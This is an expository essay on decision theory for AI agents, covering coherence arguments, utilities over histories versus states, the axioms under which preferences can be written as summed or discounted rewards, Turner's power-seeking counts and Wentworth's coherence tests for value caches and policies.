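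Shah objects that maximising expected utility doesn't imply having goals. A robot that only twitches maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches. An agent that always chooses the option labelled "A" also maximises some utility function. Nobody can exploit either, but neither is goal-directed in the ordinary sense. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts this point, since an agent's utility function could always rank its actual history above every other.

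Shah also points out that in a world with no uncertainty, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require little more than transitive preferences. If AI would still be dangerous in such a world, the danger can hardly come from the axioms. Shah does think people are likely to build goal-directed systems, but the theorem can't establish that prediction about what people will do.

Some defenders reply that coherence arguments were meant only for agents that already have goals. One commenter on Shah's essay adds that training will supply the goals. If developers grade an AI system on later results, it will do badly whenever it goes round in circles, so training should remove any preference for doing so. This seems a good reason to expect trained systems to care about outcomes. But as another commenter replies, it is an extra premise, and Shah's point was that the argument needs one. *Comment on Coherence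 arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* likewise calls Shah's argument technically sound, but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

Grace proposes that coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, because it can make some behaviour more likely. Whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, rather than those an observer could invent for it. For example, suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple are enjoying each other's company, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple resolve their disagreement.

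Grace's more realistic example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership no better than the original $5 one. Perhaps the program wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it wanted a good membership and a low price, and weighed them inconsistently from one choice to the next, it has a reason to change how it chooses.

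Grace expects such changes to reduce waste and leave the agent's aims much as they were. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a red ball and any number of blue balls from 10 to 15. It might buy a red ball for 15 blue balls and sell it for 10, losing 5 each time. If it changes to avoid this loss, it will more likely settle on a fixed price of about 12 than develop an unrelated desire, such as to ride a dolphin. It will then be more goal-directed, because it will get more of what it already wanted.

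This argument applies to agents that start out wanting ordinary things, like money or gym memberships. Grace accepts that an agent that values a red ball at 15 blue balls on Tuesdays and 10 on other days is coherent, so it is under no internal pressure to change. The same is true of a robot that really wants its exact sequence of twitches. Grace thinks few agents will start out that way, which is plausible, but this is again a premise about what agents care about.

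Grace also doesn't know how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and notes that hundreds of thousands of years haven't made humans coherent. If a system has nothing like preferences, the coherence arguments may not apply to it. One commenter on Grace's essay thinks the main thing missing is an account of what makes an agent goal-directed, rather than a probabilistic argument of this kind. Any agent's behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility, so that description doesn't explain what goal-directedness is. Grace's appeal to inner preferences partly answers this objection, but Grace admits that it isn't clear which parts of an agent's workings should count as preferences.

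### Adding up local values

A utility function over histories can represent any want, but it rules out no behaviour. One commenter on Tyre's essay suggests a compromise, in which the utility of a history is a weighted sum of local values, one for each position of a small window that slides along the history. Each value depends only on what appears in the window. If the window covers a single step, the values are rewards like Sam's.

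A one-step window can't represent fairness over time. Suppose a parent has one sweet a day to give to either Ann or Ben, and over two days would rather each child got one. The parent therefore ranks Ann–Ben and Ben–Ann above both Ann–Ann and Ben–Ben. If each day has its own score, which depends only on who gets the sweet that day, then

score(Ann–Ben) + score(Ben–Ann) = score(Ann–Ann) + score(Ben–Ben)

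because both sides contain the same four daily scores. So Ann–Ben and Ben–Ann can't both score higher than the other two. This holds even if the scores are different on different dates, so indexing the numbers to time doesn't help.

A two-day window can solve the two-day problem by giving a point whenever the sweet goes to a different child from the day before. Over thirty days, though, strict alternation would score 29, while fifteen days of Ann followed by fifteen of Ben would score only 1, even though both split the sweets equally. A parent who cares only about equal shares needs a window that covers the whole month, or a running tally. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) likewise hold in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that rewards that depend only on the current state can't express preferences that extend over time. They list reward machines as one alternative. These keep track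 of relevant past events and can give different rewards for the same state, so one could keep the tally of sweets.

Promises raise the same difficulty, because the window has to include both the making and the keeping of the promise. Total welfare is easier. The commenter imagines sliding a person-sized window over all of space and time, scoring how well the person in it is doing, or 0 if there is nobody, and adding up the scores. The commenter applies the idea to average welfare too, but an average requires dividing by the number of people who ever live, which can't be determined from any small window.

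Another commenter replies that ordinary rewards can represent total welfare just as well, if the reward at each moment is everyone's net happiness at that moment. The remaining objection is that, according to relativity, the universe has no single present moment to score.

### Directions and propositions

Tyre tentatively suggests treating preferences as directions of change. In any situation, an agent prefers to move some ways rather than others, and these preferences can change as it moves. For example, it may want to go from a to b, from b to c, and from c back to a. Tyre compares these preferences to gradients, but a true gradient is the slope of some function, and no function can increase all the way around a loop. We can turn the directions into a ranking if they form no loops. Otherwise, we know where the agent wants to go next but not which of two distant situations it prefers.

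*Is strong coherence anti-natural* similarly describes values as context-dependent influences on decisions. It draws on shard theory, according to which a learned value has more influence in situations like those where the agent was rewarded for acting on it.

This flexibility brings back the old problem, since we can say of any policy that the agent prefers whatever the policy prescribes. One commenter would accept Tyre's proposal if it also required that when you can predict you will want something, you want it now. Another compares this to a market in which today's price equals the expected price tomorrow. The condition excludes some patterns of changing preference, but it doesn't determine what the agent should want in the first place.

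Another option is to assign utilities to propositions, an approach that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed. *Separability*, a textbook chapter, applies the idea to someone looking for somewhere to live. Strictly speaking, they don't have preferences between flats but between propositions, such as "I rent a central flat of 40 m² for £500 a month". In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, the value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If X can be true in two ways, A and B, then

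V(X) = P(A | X) · V(A) + P(B | X) · V(B)

For the concert fan, "I have a ticket" is worth 9 and "I have no ticket" is worth 3, the same values that backward induction gave. So the ticket does get a value here, one that changes with the fan's beliefs. However, V(X) measures how welcome the news of X would be, which can differ from how useful it would be to bring X about. "I am in hospital" is usually bad news, but if you are seriously ill, going to hospital may be the best thing you can do.

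Propositions can be about promises, shares of sweets, the welfare of everyone who ever lives, or the agent's own wants, as when someone wishes they didn't want pizza. The agent doesn't need to imagine complete histories, because in Bolker's mathematics one can always divide a proposition into more detailed ones. But "I always do what π prescribes" is also a proposition, so this theory doesn't exclude any behaviour either.

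| Utility or preference attaches to | Keeping a promise | Equal shares over a month | Total welfare over all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary states | Only if the state records the promise | Only if the state records past shares | Only if the state records past welfare |
| Local values, added up | Only if one window covers the making and the keeping | Only if one window covers the month | Yes |
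| Directions of change | Only if the situation records the promise | Only if the directions form no loops | Only if the directions form no loops |
| Propositions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whole histories | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Attaching utility to histories or propositions is the safer way to represent what someone wants, because it leaves nothing out. But it is too permissive to predict what they will do unless we add assumptions about which features of a history matter to them.

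### Which outcomes make power useful?

Alex Turner has shown how much predictions can depend on the choice of outcomes. Turner starts with any ranking of outcomes that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and considers all the rankings produced by swapping the outcomes around, which also satisfy the axioms. We can then ask for what share of these rankings the agent does best by gaining power, meaning the ability to reach many different outcomes.

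Suppose an agent will make three button presses, choosing left or right each time. If it presses left first, it is locked in an empty room, and the other two presses do nothing. If it presses right first, the other two presses take it to one of four other rooms. Assume it ranks the outcomes without ties.

If the outcomes are the five rooms, there are 120 possible rankings. The best room is one of the four on the right in 96 of them, or 80%. So if we know only that an agent has coherent preferences over rooms, and we consider each ranking equally likely, we should expect it to press right, which keeps its options open.

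If the outcomes are whole sequences of presses, there are eight. Four begin with left and four with right, because the history records which buttons the agent presses in the locked room even though they do nothing. The best sequence is equally likely to begin with either button, so coherence gives us no reason to expect the agent to press right. Turner shows more generally that most utility functions favour gaining power when utility attaches to states, in the settings the theorems cover, but most do not when it attaches to histories of actions and observations.

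These counts treat every ranking as equally likely, but people don't choose an agent's goals at random. Someone who builds an agent to stay in the empty room has given it one of the other 24 rankings of rooms.

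## When can preferences over histories be written as rewards added up over time?

A utility function over whole histories can represent a preference for keeping a promise or sharing sweets fairly, but planning with it is laborious. To work backwards from the end of the month, the parent with one sweet to give each day would need a value for each of more than a billion histories. Sam needed only two values, because each weekend brought its own reward and the rewards added up. So it would help to know which preferences over histories can be written as rewards added up over time.

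Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn from rewards), proposed in 2004 that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be described as maximising the expected sum of a single number received at each step. This is called the reward hypothesis.

The hypothesis is easy to satisfy if a goal only has to single out one policy, and that policy depends only on the current state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that the reward can then be 1 for each action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other. But Abel and Ho (2026) note in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that no such reward can separate certain sets of acceptable policies from the rest. It is harder still to find rewards that reproduce an agent's whole ranking of lotteries over histories, because the agent also ranks the courses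 it would rather not take.

### Rewards that depend on the entire past

In an example from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, an agent takes one of two routes from a start state to a middle state, then goes on to one of two end states. Say that the start is home, the middle is a town, the routes are a coast road and a mountain road, and the ends are a lake and a city. Taken separately, the coast road is at least as good as the mountain road, and going from the town to the lake is at least as good as going from there to the city. The columns below give utilities that satisfy successively stronger axioms.

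| Trip | Von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms only | With memorylessness | With additivity | With indifference to the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast road only | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mountain road only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Town to lake only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Town to city only | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Coast road, then lake | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Coast road, then city | 3 | 3.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mountain road, then lake | 2 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
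| Mountain road, then city | 5 | 5.5 | 4 | 5 |

In the first column, the lake is better than the city after the coast road, by 6 to 3, but the city is better than the lake after the mountain road, by 5 to 2. So when the agent reaches the town, it has to remember which road it took to decide where to go next.

We can still find rewards for this agent. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, define the reward for a step t after a history h as the utility that the step adds:

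r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t is the history h followed by the step t. Going on to the lake earns 6 − 2 = 4 after the coast road, but only 2 − 1 = 1 after the mountain road. If the empty history has utility 0, the rewards along any history add up to its utility, because each intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once. So the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough for the reward hypothesis if a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. But an agent would have to remember its whole history to compute such a reward, and it would need a separate value for being in the town for each way of getting there, so this kind of reward wouldn't save the parent with the sweets any work.

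### Memorylessness

To get a reward that depends only on the current step, we need to restrict the agent's preferences further. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's weakest extra axiom is memorylessness. Suppose τ is a history that ends in some state, and L and M are lotteries over what happens from that state on. Then

τ·L ⪰ τ·M if and only if L ⪰ M

where ⪰ means "is at least as good as". In other words, the agent can ignore how it reached a state when it compares futures from there. They prove that preferences satisfy this axiom and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if and only if some utility function that represents them has the form

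u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t) · u(τ)

where t is a step, τ is any history that can follow it, and m(t) is a positive number. Each step contributes a reward and also multiplies the utility of everything after it.

The proof uses the fact, from the example of the holidays in Cardiff and Bangkok, that preferences over lotteries determine utilities except for the choice of zero and unit. Under memorylessness, the agent ranks lotteries over what follows t the same way whether or not t comes first. So u(t·τ) and u(τ) can differ only in their zero and unit, with r(t) adjusting the zero and m(t) the unit.

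In the second column of the table, the coast road has a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 0.5, and the mountain road has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 1.5. Perhaps the coast road is more pleasant but leaves the traveller too tired to fully enjoy the destination. Taking the coast road to the lake is then worth 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. The agent now prefers the lake whichever road it took, so it can choose a destination without remembering the road. But it prefers taking the mountain road to the city, which is worth 1 + 1.5 × 3 = 5.5, to taking the coast road to the lake, even though the coast road and the lake each have the higher reward. Memorylessness allows either ranking of these two trips.

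### Additivity and indifference to the path

In an ordinary MDP without discounting, rewards simply add up, so every multiplier is 1. This takes a stronger axiom, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call additivity. Suppose τ₁ and τ₂ are histories that end in the same state, L and M are lotteries that start there, and N and K are any other lotteries. Then

p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N ⪰ p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K

if and only if the same holds with τ₂ in place of τ₁. Memorylessness is the special case in which N and K are the same and τ₂ is empty.

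Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh concede that this axiom is hard to interpret, but they give an easier condition that can replace it when preferences are memoryless. Applied to the trips, it requires the agent to be indifferent between two coin flips. One is between the coast road and the lake or the mountain road and the city, and the other is between the coast road and the city or the mountain road and the lake. Both flips give each road and each destination an equal chance, and only the pairings differ. The second column fails this test because the flips are worth 4.75 and 5.25, while in the third column both are worth 5. The parent with the sweets also fails it, because they would rather flip a coin between Ann–Ben and Ben–Ann than between Ann–Ann and Ben–Ben.

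Economists have encountered the same restriction in models of saving and work. If a worker's utility is a sum of terms, one for each year's wage, the worker is indifferent between a single coin flip that fixes the wage at 20 or 40 for life and a new flip every year, because each year's chances are the same under both options. Sargent and Stachurski explain that a strict preference between such options is incompatible with additive utility, and report that experimental and observational data contradict the additive model in many settings.

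The strongest of the three axioms makes only the start and the end of a history count. If all states are reachable from some starting state, the utility then has the form

u(τ) = φ(last state) − φ(first state)

where φ, called a potential function, assigns a number to each state. In the fourth column, φ is 0 for home, 2 for the town, 6 for the lake and 5 for the city, and the choice of road makes no difference. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest that chess and freestyle swimming are like this, whereas in figure skating it matters how the competitor gets to the end.

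Here φ is a static utility function, because it assigns a fixed number to each momentary state. The concert fan's preferences fit this form, but those of the traveller who enjoyed three days in Paris do not, because any trip that ends in the state where it began has a utility of zero.

### Discounts that depend on the step

Additivity rules out discounting, unless one treats a discount factor of 0.8 as a one in five chance that everything stops after each step. Bowling and colleagues therefore propose an axiom that covers both discounted and undiscounted rewards. Suppose an agent prefers future A to future B. If some step t comes first, the agent should still prefer A, but the gap between the two should shrink by a factor γ(t), which may depend on t but not on A and B. They express this without mentioning utilities, as an indifference between two lotteries:

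1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · A

The symbol ~ means that the agent is indifferent, and γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. This is the temporal γ-indifference axiom.

For example, suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 4, and the step t has a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.5. Then t followed by A is worth 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, and t followed by B is worth 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the gap between A and B shrinks from 6 to 3 when t comes first. The axiom's weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The left-hand lottery is worth 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 4, and the right-hand one is worth 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 10. Both equal 16/3, or about 5.33.

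With only two futures, we can choose γ(t) to fit, but a third can make this impossible. Suppose a future C is worth 0, but t followed by C is worth 2. The gap between B and C then shrinks from 4 to 1, a factor of 0.25, so no single γ(t) works for all three. Memorylessness also fails. A lottery with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of C is worth 4, the same as B, but after t the lottery is worth 3.6 and B only 3. Preferences that add two goals with different discount rates have the same problem, because the gaps shrink at different rates for different goods.

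Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy this axiom and the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if and only if some utility function that represents them has the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

with a utility of 0 for the empty history. One direction of the proof takes only a few lines. If B is the empty history, the indifference reduces to u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t) · u(A), and u(t) is the reward.

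This is the formula for memoryless preferences, with the multiplier capped at 1. Bowling and colleagues show that their axiom is equivalent to additivity if γ(t) is 1 for every step, and to memorylessness if γ(t) may also exceed 1. A discount factor of 0 needs separate treatment because nothing after that step matters, as when a game ends. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) adds a clause to memorylessness that allows for these final steps.

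The theorem is about finite histories, but policies can run forever. Bowling and colleagues assume that an agent prefers one policy to another if, from some point on, it always prefers the histories the first policy has produced so far. Abel and Ho call this a natural choice, but only one of several.

### The cliff

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example of why the discount factor may need to vary. An agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths at different levels. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. In the table below, the middle column gives the utilities Pitis assigns, and the last column gives the values in an MDP with a fixed discount factor of 0.9 whose rewards fit the first five rows.

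| Course | Utility | Value with a fixed discount of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the low path | 100 | 100 |
| Start on the middle path, jump down at once | 80 | 80 |
| Start on the middle path, walk one step, then jump down | 70 | 70 |
| Start on the high path, jump down twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| Start on the high path, walk one step, then jump down twice | 60 | 60 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 | −20 |
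| Stay on the high path | 50 | −30 |

The problem is in the last two rows, and no other fixed discount factor would solve it. On the middle path, jumping immediately is worth 80 and walking one step before jumping is worth 70, so the reward for that step must be 70 − 80γ. On the high path, the corresponding values are 70 and 60, so the reward must be 60 − 70γ. The value of staying on a path forever is its reward divided by 1 − γ. Staying on the middle path is therefore exactly 10 better than staying on the high path, whatever γ is, but the assigned utilities make it 50 worse.

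Rewards can reproduce the utilities if the discount factor can vary. For example, a step along the high path can have a reward of 25 and a discount factor of 0.5. Staying there is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and walking one step before jumping twice is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60. A step along the middle path can have a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 0.875.

Pitis argues that there is nothing irrational about these utilities, and supports this with seven axioms. They apply to prospects, each of which is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there, and Pitis assumes that preferences over prospects don't depend on the date or on earlier events. The first four axioms do the work of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The fifth requires indifference between policies that lead to identical behaviour from the starting state. The sixth, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to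 rank plans for tomorrow in the same way before and after it takes today's action. By the seventh, horizon continuity, following a policy for long enough and then switching to another must be almost as good or as bad as following the first for ever. From these Pitis derives

U(s, a then π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, π)]

where E[U(s′, π)] is the expected utility of following π from the next state, and Γ is a discount factor that depends on the state and the action.

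The axioms allow Γ to be 1 or more at some steps, as long as the distant future counts for less and less overall. Suppose an agent that tries to stay on the high path slips to the middle path half the time, and then jumps down, which is worth 80. With a reward of 25 and a Γ of 1.2, the utility X of trying to stay satisfies X = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5X + 0.5 × 80), so X is 182.5. Earlier economists had ruled out factors above 1 because repeating such a step for ever could give an unlimited utility. Pitis replies that an agent need not assess histories that cannot happen. In this example, the agent is certain to slip eventually, so it cannot repeat the step for ever.

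For some purposes, a fixed discount is still good enough. Pitis proves that for any fixed γ below 1 there is exactly one reward function that gives every action its true utility when the agent acts optimally afterwards:

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ · E[U*(s′)]

where U* is the utility under the best policy. On the cliff, the best policy is always to jump, and the value of doing so equals its utility from every path. An agent that can find the best policy will therefore behave correctly.

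An agent that can't find or carry out the best course may choose the wrong action. Suppose an agent on the high path can jump once but not twice. By the fixed-discount values, it should jump (−20) rather than stay (−30). With Pitis's varying discounts, it should stay (50) rather than jump once (−2). So a value function can be right about the best course and still misrank the courses open to an agent with limited abilities.

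### Do we need rewards at all?

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace AIXI's reward with a utility function over whole histories. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, considers every environment that a program could simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and maximises expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter show that a best policy still exists if the utility function is continuous, meaning that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. This condition is different from the continuity axiom for lotteries.

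In their example of what can otherwise go wrong, an agent may press a button once and gets a utility of 1 − 1/t if it presses on step t. Waiting one more step always gives a higher utility (0.9 on step 10, 0.99 on step 100), but an agent that never presses gets nothing. Pitis's horizon continuity also excludes this case.

The usual discounted sum of rewards is a special case of Wyeth and Hutter's utility function. So an agent can plan without memorylessness or additivity, but its best next action may then depend on its entire history. These extra axioms make planning easier, but it is less clear whether rationality requires them.

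### Promises, fairness and regret

Memorylessness can fail even when the current state contains everything relevant to predicting the future. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh motivate it with the thought that such a state should also contain everything relevant to comparing futures. But the bank balance of the person who promised to repay a loan may be enough to predict what they can buy next week without showing whether they made the promise. Wanting to pay only if they promised is sensible, but it violates memorylessness.

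Adding the promise to the state fixes this. Pitis's general method for deciding what to add treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same physical situation and the agent ranks all policies from there in the same way. Any difference in the past that affects the agent's preferences then produces a different state, so the preferences depend only on the state. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) works out the smallest memory needed for a class of preferences over finite periods. Under some further conditions, these preferences satisfy a kind of Bellman equation on the enlarged state, though the value need not be a sum of rewards.

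The memory can be much smaller than the history. The parent's running tally of Ann's sweets has only 31 possible values after thirty days. Other kinds of fairness need more memory. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) observe that we often need to judge fairness during a process as well as at its end. If the agent has to remember everyone's past benefits exactly, the number of states keeps growing. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) tries to keep the memory manageable by discounting the past.

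Rationality doesn't require additivity, just as it doesn't require memorylessness. Some goals depend on the path, and it would be odd to call a figure skater irrational for caring about hers. We can again restore additivity by enlarging the state. On the trip with the tiring coast road, the state can include the product of the multipliers so far. An agent that reaches the town by the coast road then gets 0.5 × 4 = 2 for going to the lake, and the rewards add up to 4, as they should.

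Whether preferences are memoryless and additive seems to depend on how we describe the agent's situation. If we can put anything into the state, we can always satisfy both conditions, but then the reward hypothesis rules out no more preferences than a utility function over histories does. The hypothesis is substantive only if we fix the states before asking about the agent's preferences.

More memory doesn't help when preferences violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can't represent goals that the agent regards as incomparable. Single-number rewards can't represent absolute priorities either. Suppose no amount of money would make someone accept even a tiny risk of breaking a promise. No gamble between getting rich with the promise kept and breaking the promise is exactly as good as staying poor with the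 promise kept, so the continuity axiom fails. Shakerinava and colleagues show that without continuity, memoryless preferences can still be written as rewards for each step, but each reward is a list of numbers. The agent compares the totals for the first number and uses the second only to break ties.

Fairness can also conflict with independence. Suppose the parent has one sweet, doesn't mind which child gets it, and would rather toss a coin than give it directly to either. If the outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Ben gets it", independence requires the parent to be indifferent between tossing the coin and choosing a child. Once the coin has landed for Ann, a parent who looks only at the remaining options should want to toss it again. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, note that philosophers have mostly discussed this kind of inconsistency in connection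 with risk, but that fairness raises it too. A parent who counts "Ann won a fair toss" as a different outcome from "I chose Ann" can satisfy independence and stick to the result, as long as they remember the toss.

Bowling and colleagues consider a condition weaker than independence, called sequential consistency, which they find much harder to reject. It requires that an agent's preferences about what to do after a given history stay the same when that history goes from being possible to being certain. A limit on an average can violate this. Suppose a factory wants the highest profit it can get with expected emissions of at most 1. Running dirty earns 10 and emits 2, while running clean earns 6 and emits 1. If the factory is sure to run, it must run clean. If a fair coin decides whether it runs or stands idle, it can plan to run dirty, since its expected emissions are then 0.5 × 2 = 1. But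 if the coin flip has it run and the factory applies its limit afresh, it must run clean. What it should do then depends on whether it might have stood idle, which seems a poor reason to choose differently once it is running.

Regret also makes the value of an outcome depend on what else might have happened, but this seems more reasonable here. Many people prefer a million pounds for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. If the outcomes are just amounts of money, this pair of choices, known as the Allais paradox, violates independence. But getting nothing may be worse for someone who turned down a certain million than for someone who would probably have got nothing anyway.

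*Counterfactual Desirability* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2017) extends Jeffrey's decision theory to propositions about what would have happened, and shows that people with preferences about such counterfactuals can still be maximising desirability. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to outcomes that include what would have resulted from the options the agent didn't take.

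If someone minds regret only as a feeling, we can represent this with rewards by adding some memory to the state. For example, a person who turned down raffle ticket 17 feels bad when they hear it won, so the state has to record that they turned it down. Someone might instead mind having missed the prize even if they never find out. Their history of states and actions could then be the same whether ticket 17 won or lost, so no utility function over such histories can represent what they care about.

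## What does coherence require of a value function?

So far we have started from an agent's preferences and looked for rewards or values to represent them. We can also start from the values and ask whether they fit together well enough to serve any end at all. The model-free concert fan, for example, had a stored value for the ticket but had never worked it out from an end. For an agent with many such values, Wentworth proposes a test in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* that compares each stored value only with its neighbours.

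### Checking a store of values

A cache is a store of results that a program would otherwise have to compute again. Wentworth's first example is a program for the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), where each number after the second is the sum of the two before it. Suppose its cache contains 3, 5 and 11 in a row. Since 3 + 5 is 8, we can tell without looking at any other entries that at least one of these is wrong. Wentworth calls a cache coherent when every small group of entries satisfies the relation it should.

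An agent's stored instrumental values form a cache too. In Wentworth's number game, a player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and ten turns in which to change it. On each turn the player makes one of four moves:

- double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone
- add 2
- subtract 1
- halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1

A move that would take the number below 0 or above 99 does nothing. Only the final number earns a score.

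Suppose the score is the final number itself, and the player has 23 with two turns left. The four moves lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70. Moving to 70 looks best, but the player can then reach only 72 on the last turn. From 25 they can reach 3 × 25 + 1 = 76, so 23 is worth 76. If Vₜ is the value of a number after t turns, the stored values should satisfy

V₈(23) = max[ V₉(23), V₉(25), V₉(22), V₉(70) ]

This is the Bellman equation with no reward along the way. The table gives the four values on the right under two scoring rules.

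| Next number | Value if the score is n | Value if the score is 100 − n |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 70 | 78 |
| 25 | 76 | 76 |
| 22 | 24 | 89 |
| 70 | 72 | 65 |
| Highest, and so the value of 23 | 76 | 89 |

Suppose that, under the first scoring rule, someone changes the stored V₉(22) from 24 to 90. The equation for 23 fails because 76 is no longer the highest of the four values. The equation for 22 also fails, because no number within one move of 22 scores 90. We found both failures by checking only a handful of the cache's 1,100 entries. A player who trusts the cache and has 23 with two turns left will subtract 1 and finish with 24 at best, when they could have had 76. A player who never comes within reach of 22 on that turn loses nothing.

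A single wrong entry before the end always breaks its own equation, but a wrong final score may not break any. For example, if we lower the stored final score of a number that no sensible player would have chosen, the cache is still coherent, but for a slightly different scoring rule.

The two columns of the table show why the test can't detect this. The scoring rules favour opposite ends of the scale, so the best move from 23 is to add 2 under one and subtract 1 under the other. But in both columns the same equation links the value of 23 to the values of 23, 25, 22 and 70 at the next step. The scoring rule directly sets only the values at the last step. Wentworth therefore describes the conditions between steps as a property of the environment, not of the agent's goals.

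People's stored values can easily become incoherent. For example, someone may tell us that broccoli is healthy, and we then value it more without working out why. Wentworth compares some ideas to viruses because they consist largely of the claim that spreading them is very important. A person who stores that value will spread the idea whether or not doing so serves anything they care about.

An agent acting on values that fail the test may still maximise a utility function over final states, so Wentworth's conclusion that it does not is slightly too strong. If we add 100 to every value stored for turn 5, the equations linking turn 5 to the neighbouring turns fail, but the player still ranks the options on every turn as before and plays just as well. Only the order of the values at a given time affects the agent's choices, so a better test would look at the choices themselves.

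### From values to policies

Wentworth's second test checks whether a coherent value function fits an agent's policy. It applies to any policy, whether or not the agent stores values. Suppose an agent can keep the food it has at time 1 or exchange it. It exchanges a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie.

What follows depends on how we treat ties. Suppose an agent must choose at random between options of equal value. This agent never randomises, so each choice shows a strict preference, and the values at time 2 must satisfy

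V₂(cookie) > V₂(pizza) > V₂(carrot) > V₂(cookie)

This is impossible, so no value function fits. Suppose instead that the agent may choose freely between options of equal value. Each > then becomes ≥, so the three foods must all have the same value. Giving everything the same value would fit any policy, so Wentworth excludes that case. The agent may still have real preferences about other things. But if enough cycles link enough things, all the values have to be equal, and no allowed value function fits the policy.

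All these values are for the same date, so the test allows a ticket's value to change between dates in the ways that cause problems for a static utility function.

### The toy coherence theorem

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) generalizes the cookie example. It uses a deterministic MDP, where the current state and action determine the next state. The agent observes the state and can base its choice on the state and the time. Utility depends only on the final state.

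Suppose an agent in a three-room house can move from any room to any other in one step, and its policy is to stay where it is. If it starts in the kitchen, it ends there, although it could have ended in the bedroom or the hall. For this to be optimal, the kitchen must be at least as good as the other two rooms. By the same reasoning, the bedroom and the hall must each be at least as good as the other rooms. All three must therefore have the same utility, in which case any policy would be optimal.

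The argument uses what the agent would do from every room. If we only watch it sit in the kitchen all day, we can't rule out that it likes the kitchen best.

The theorem generalises this. If a policy's inconsistent choices link all the final states together, the policy is optimal only when those states have equal utility. The converse also holds. A sketch of the proof follows.

1. Assume the policy is optimal for some utilities over final states, and calculate Vₜ by backward induction. The policy must then always move to a state with the highest value it can reach.
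2. Suppose that at some step the agent can move to A or B from two different states, and it chooses A from one and B from the other. Then Vₜ(A) ≥ Vₜ(B) and Vₜ(B) ≥ Vₜ(A), so the two values are equal.
3. Since the policy is optimal, Vₜ(A) is the utility of the final state that the policy reaches from A, and likewise for B. So those two final states have equal utility.
4. If the first final state must equal a second, and the second a third, then all three are equal. When such links connect every final state, all the utilities are the same.
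5. When they don't, put final states that must be equal into one group. The policy may choose states in one group over states in another, but these choices can't form a cycle, since a cycle would have forced the groups to be equal. So we can number the groups from worst to best, and the policy is optimal for those numbers.

The proof doesn't require anyone to offer the agent a trade. Wentworth and Lorell use this to answer people who say that no one will ever money-pump them, or that they would notice and stop. An agent walking around a house can fail the test without anyone exploiting it. But the theorem doesn't show that the agent loses anything by its own standards. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that none of the theorems usually cited shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk pursuing a dominated strategy, and this theorem doesn't show that either. It shows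 that some policies serve no goal of a certain kind, and an agent with incomplete preferences may never have had such a goal.

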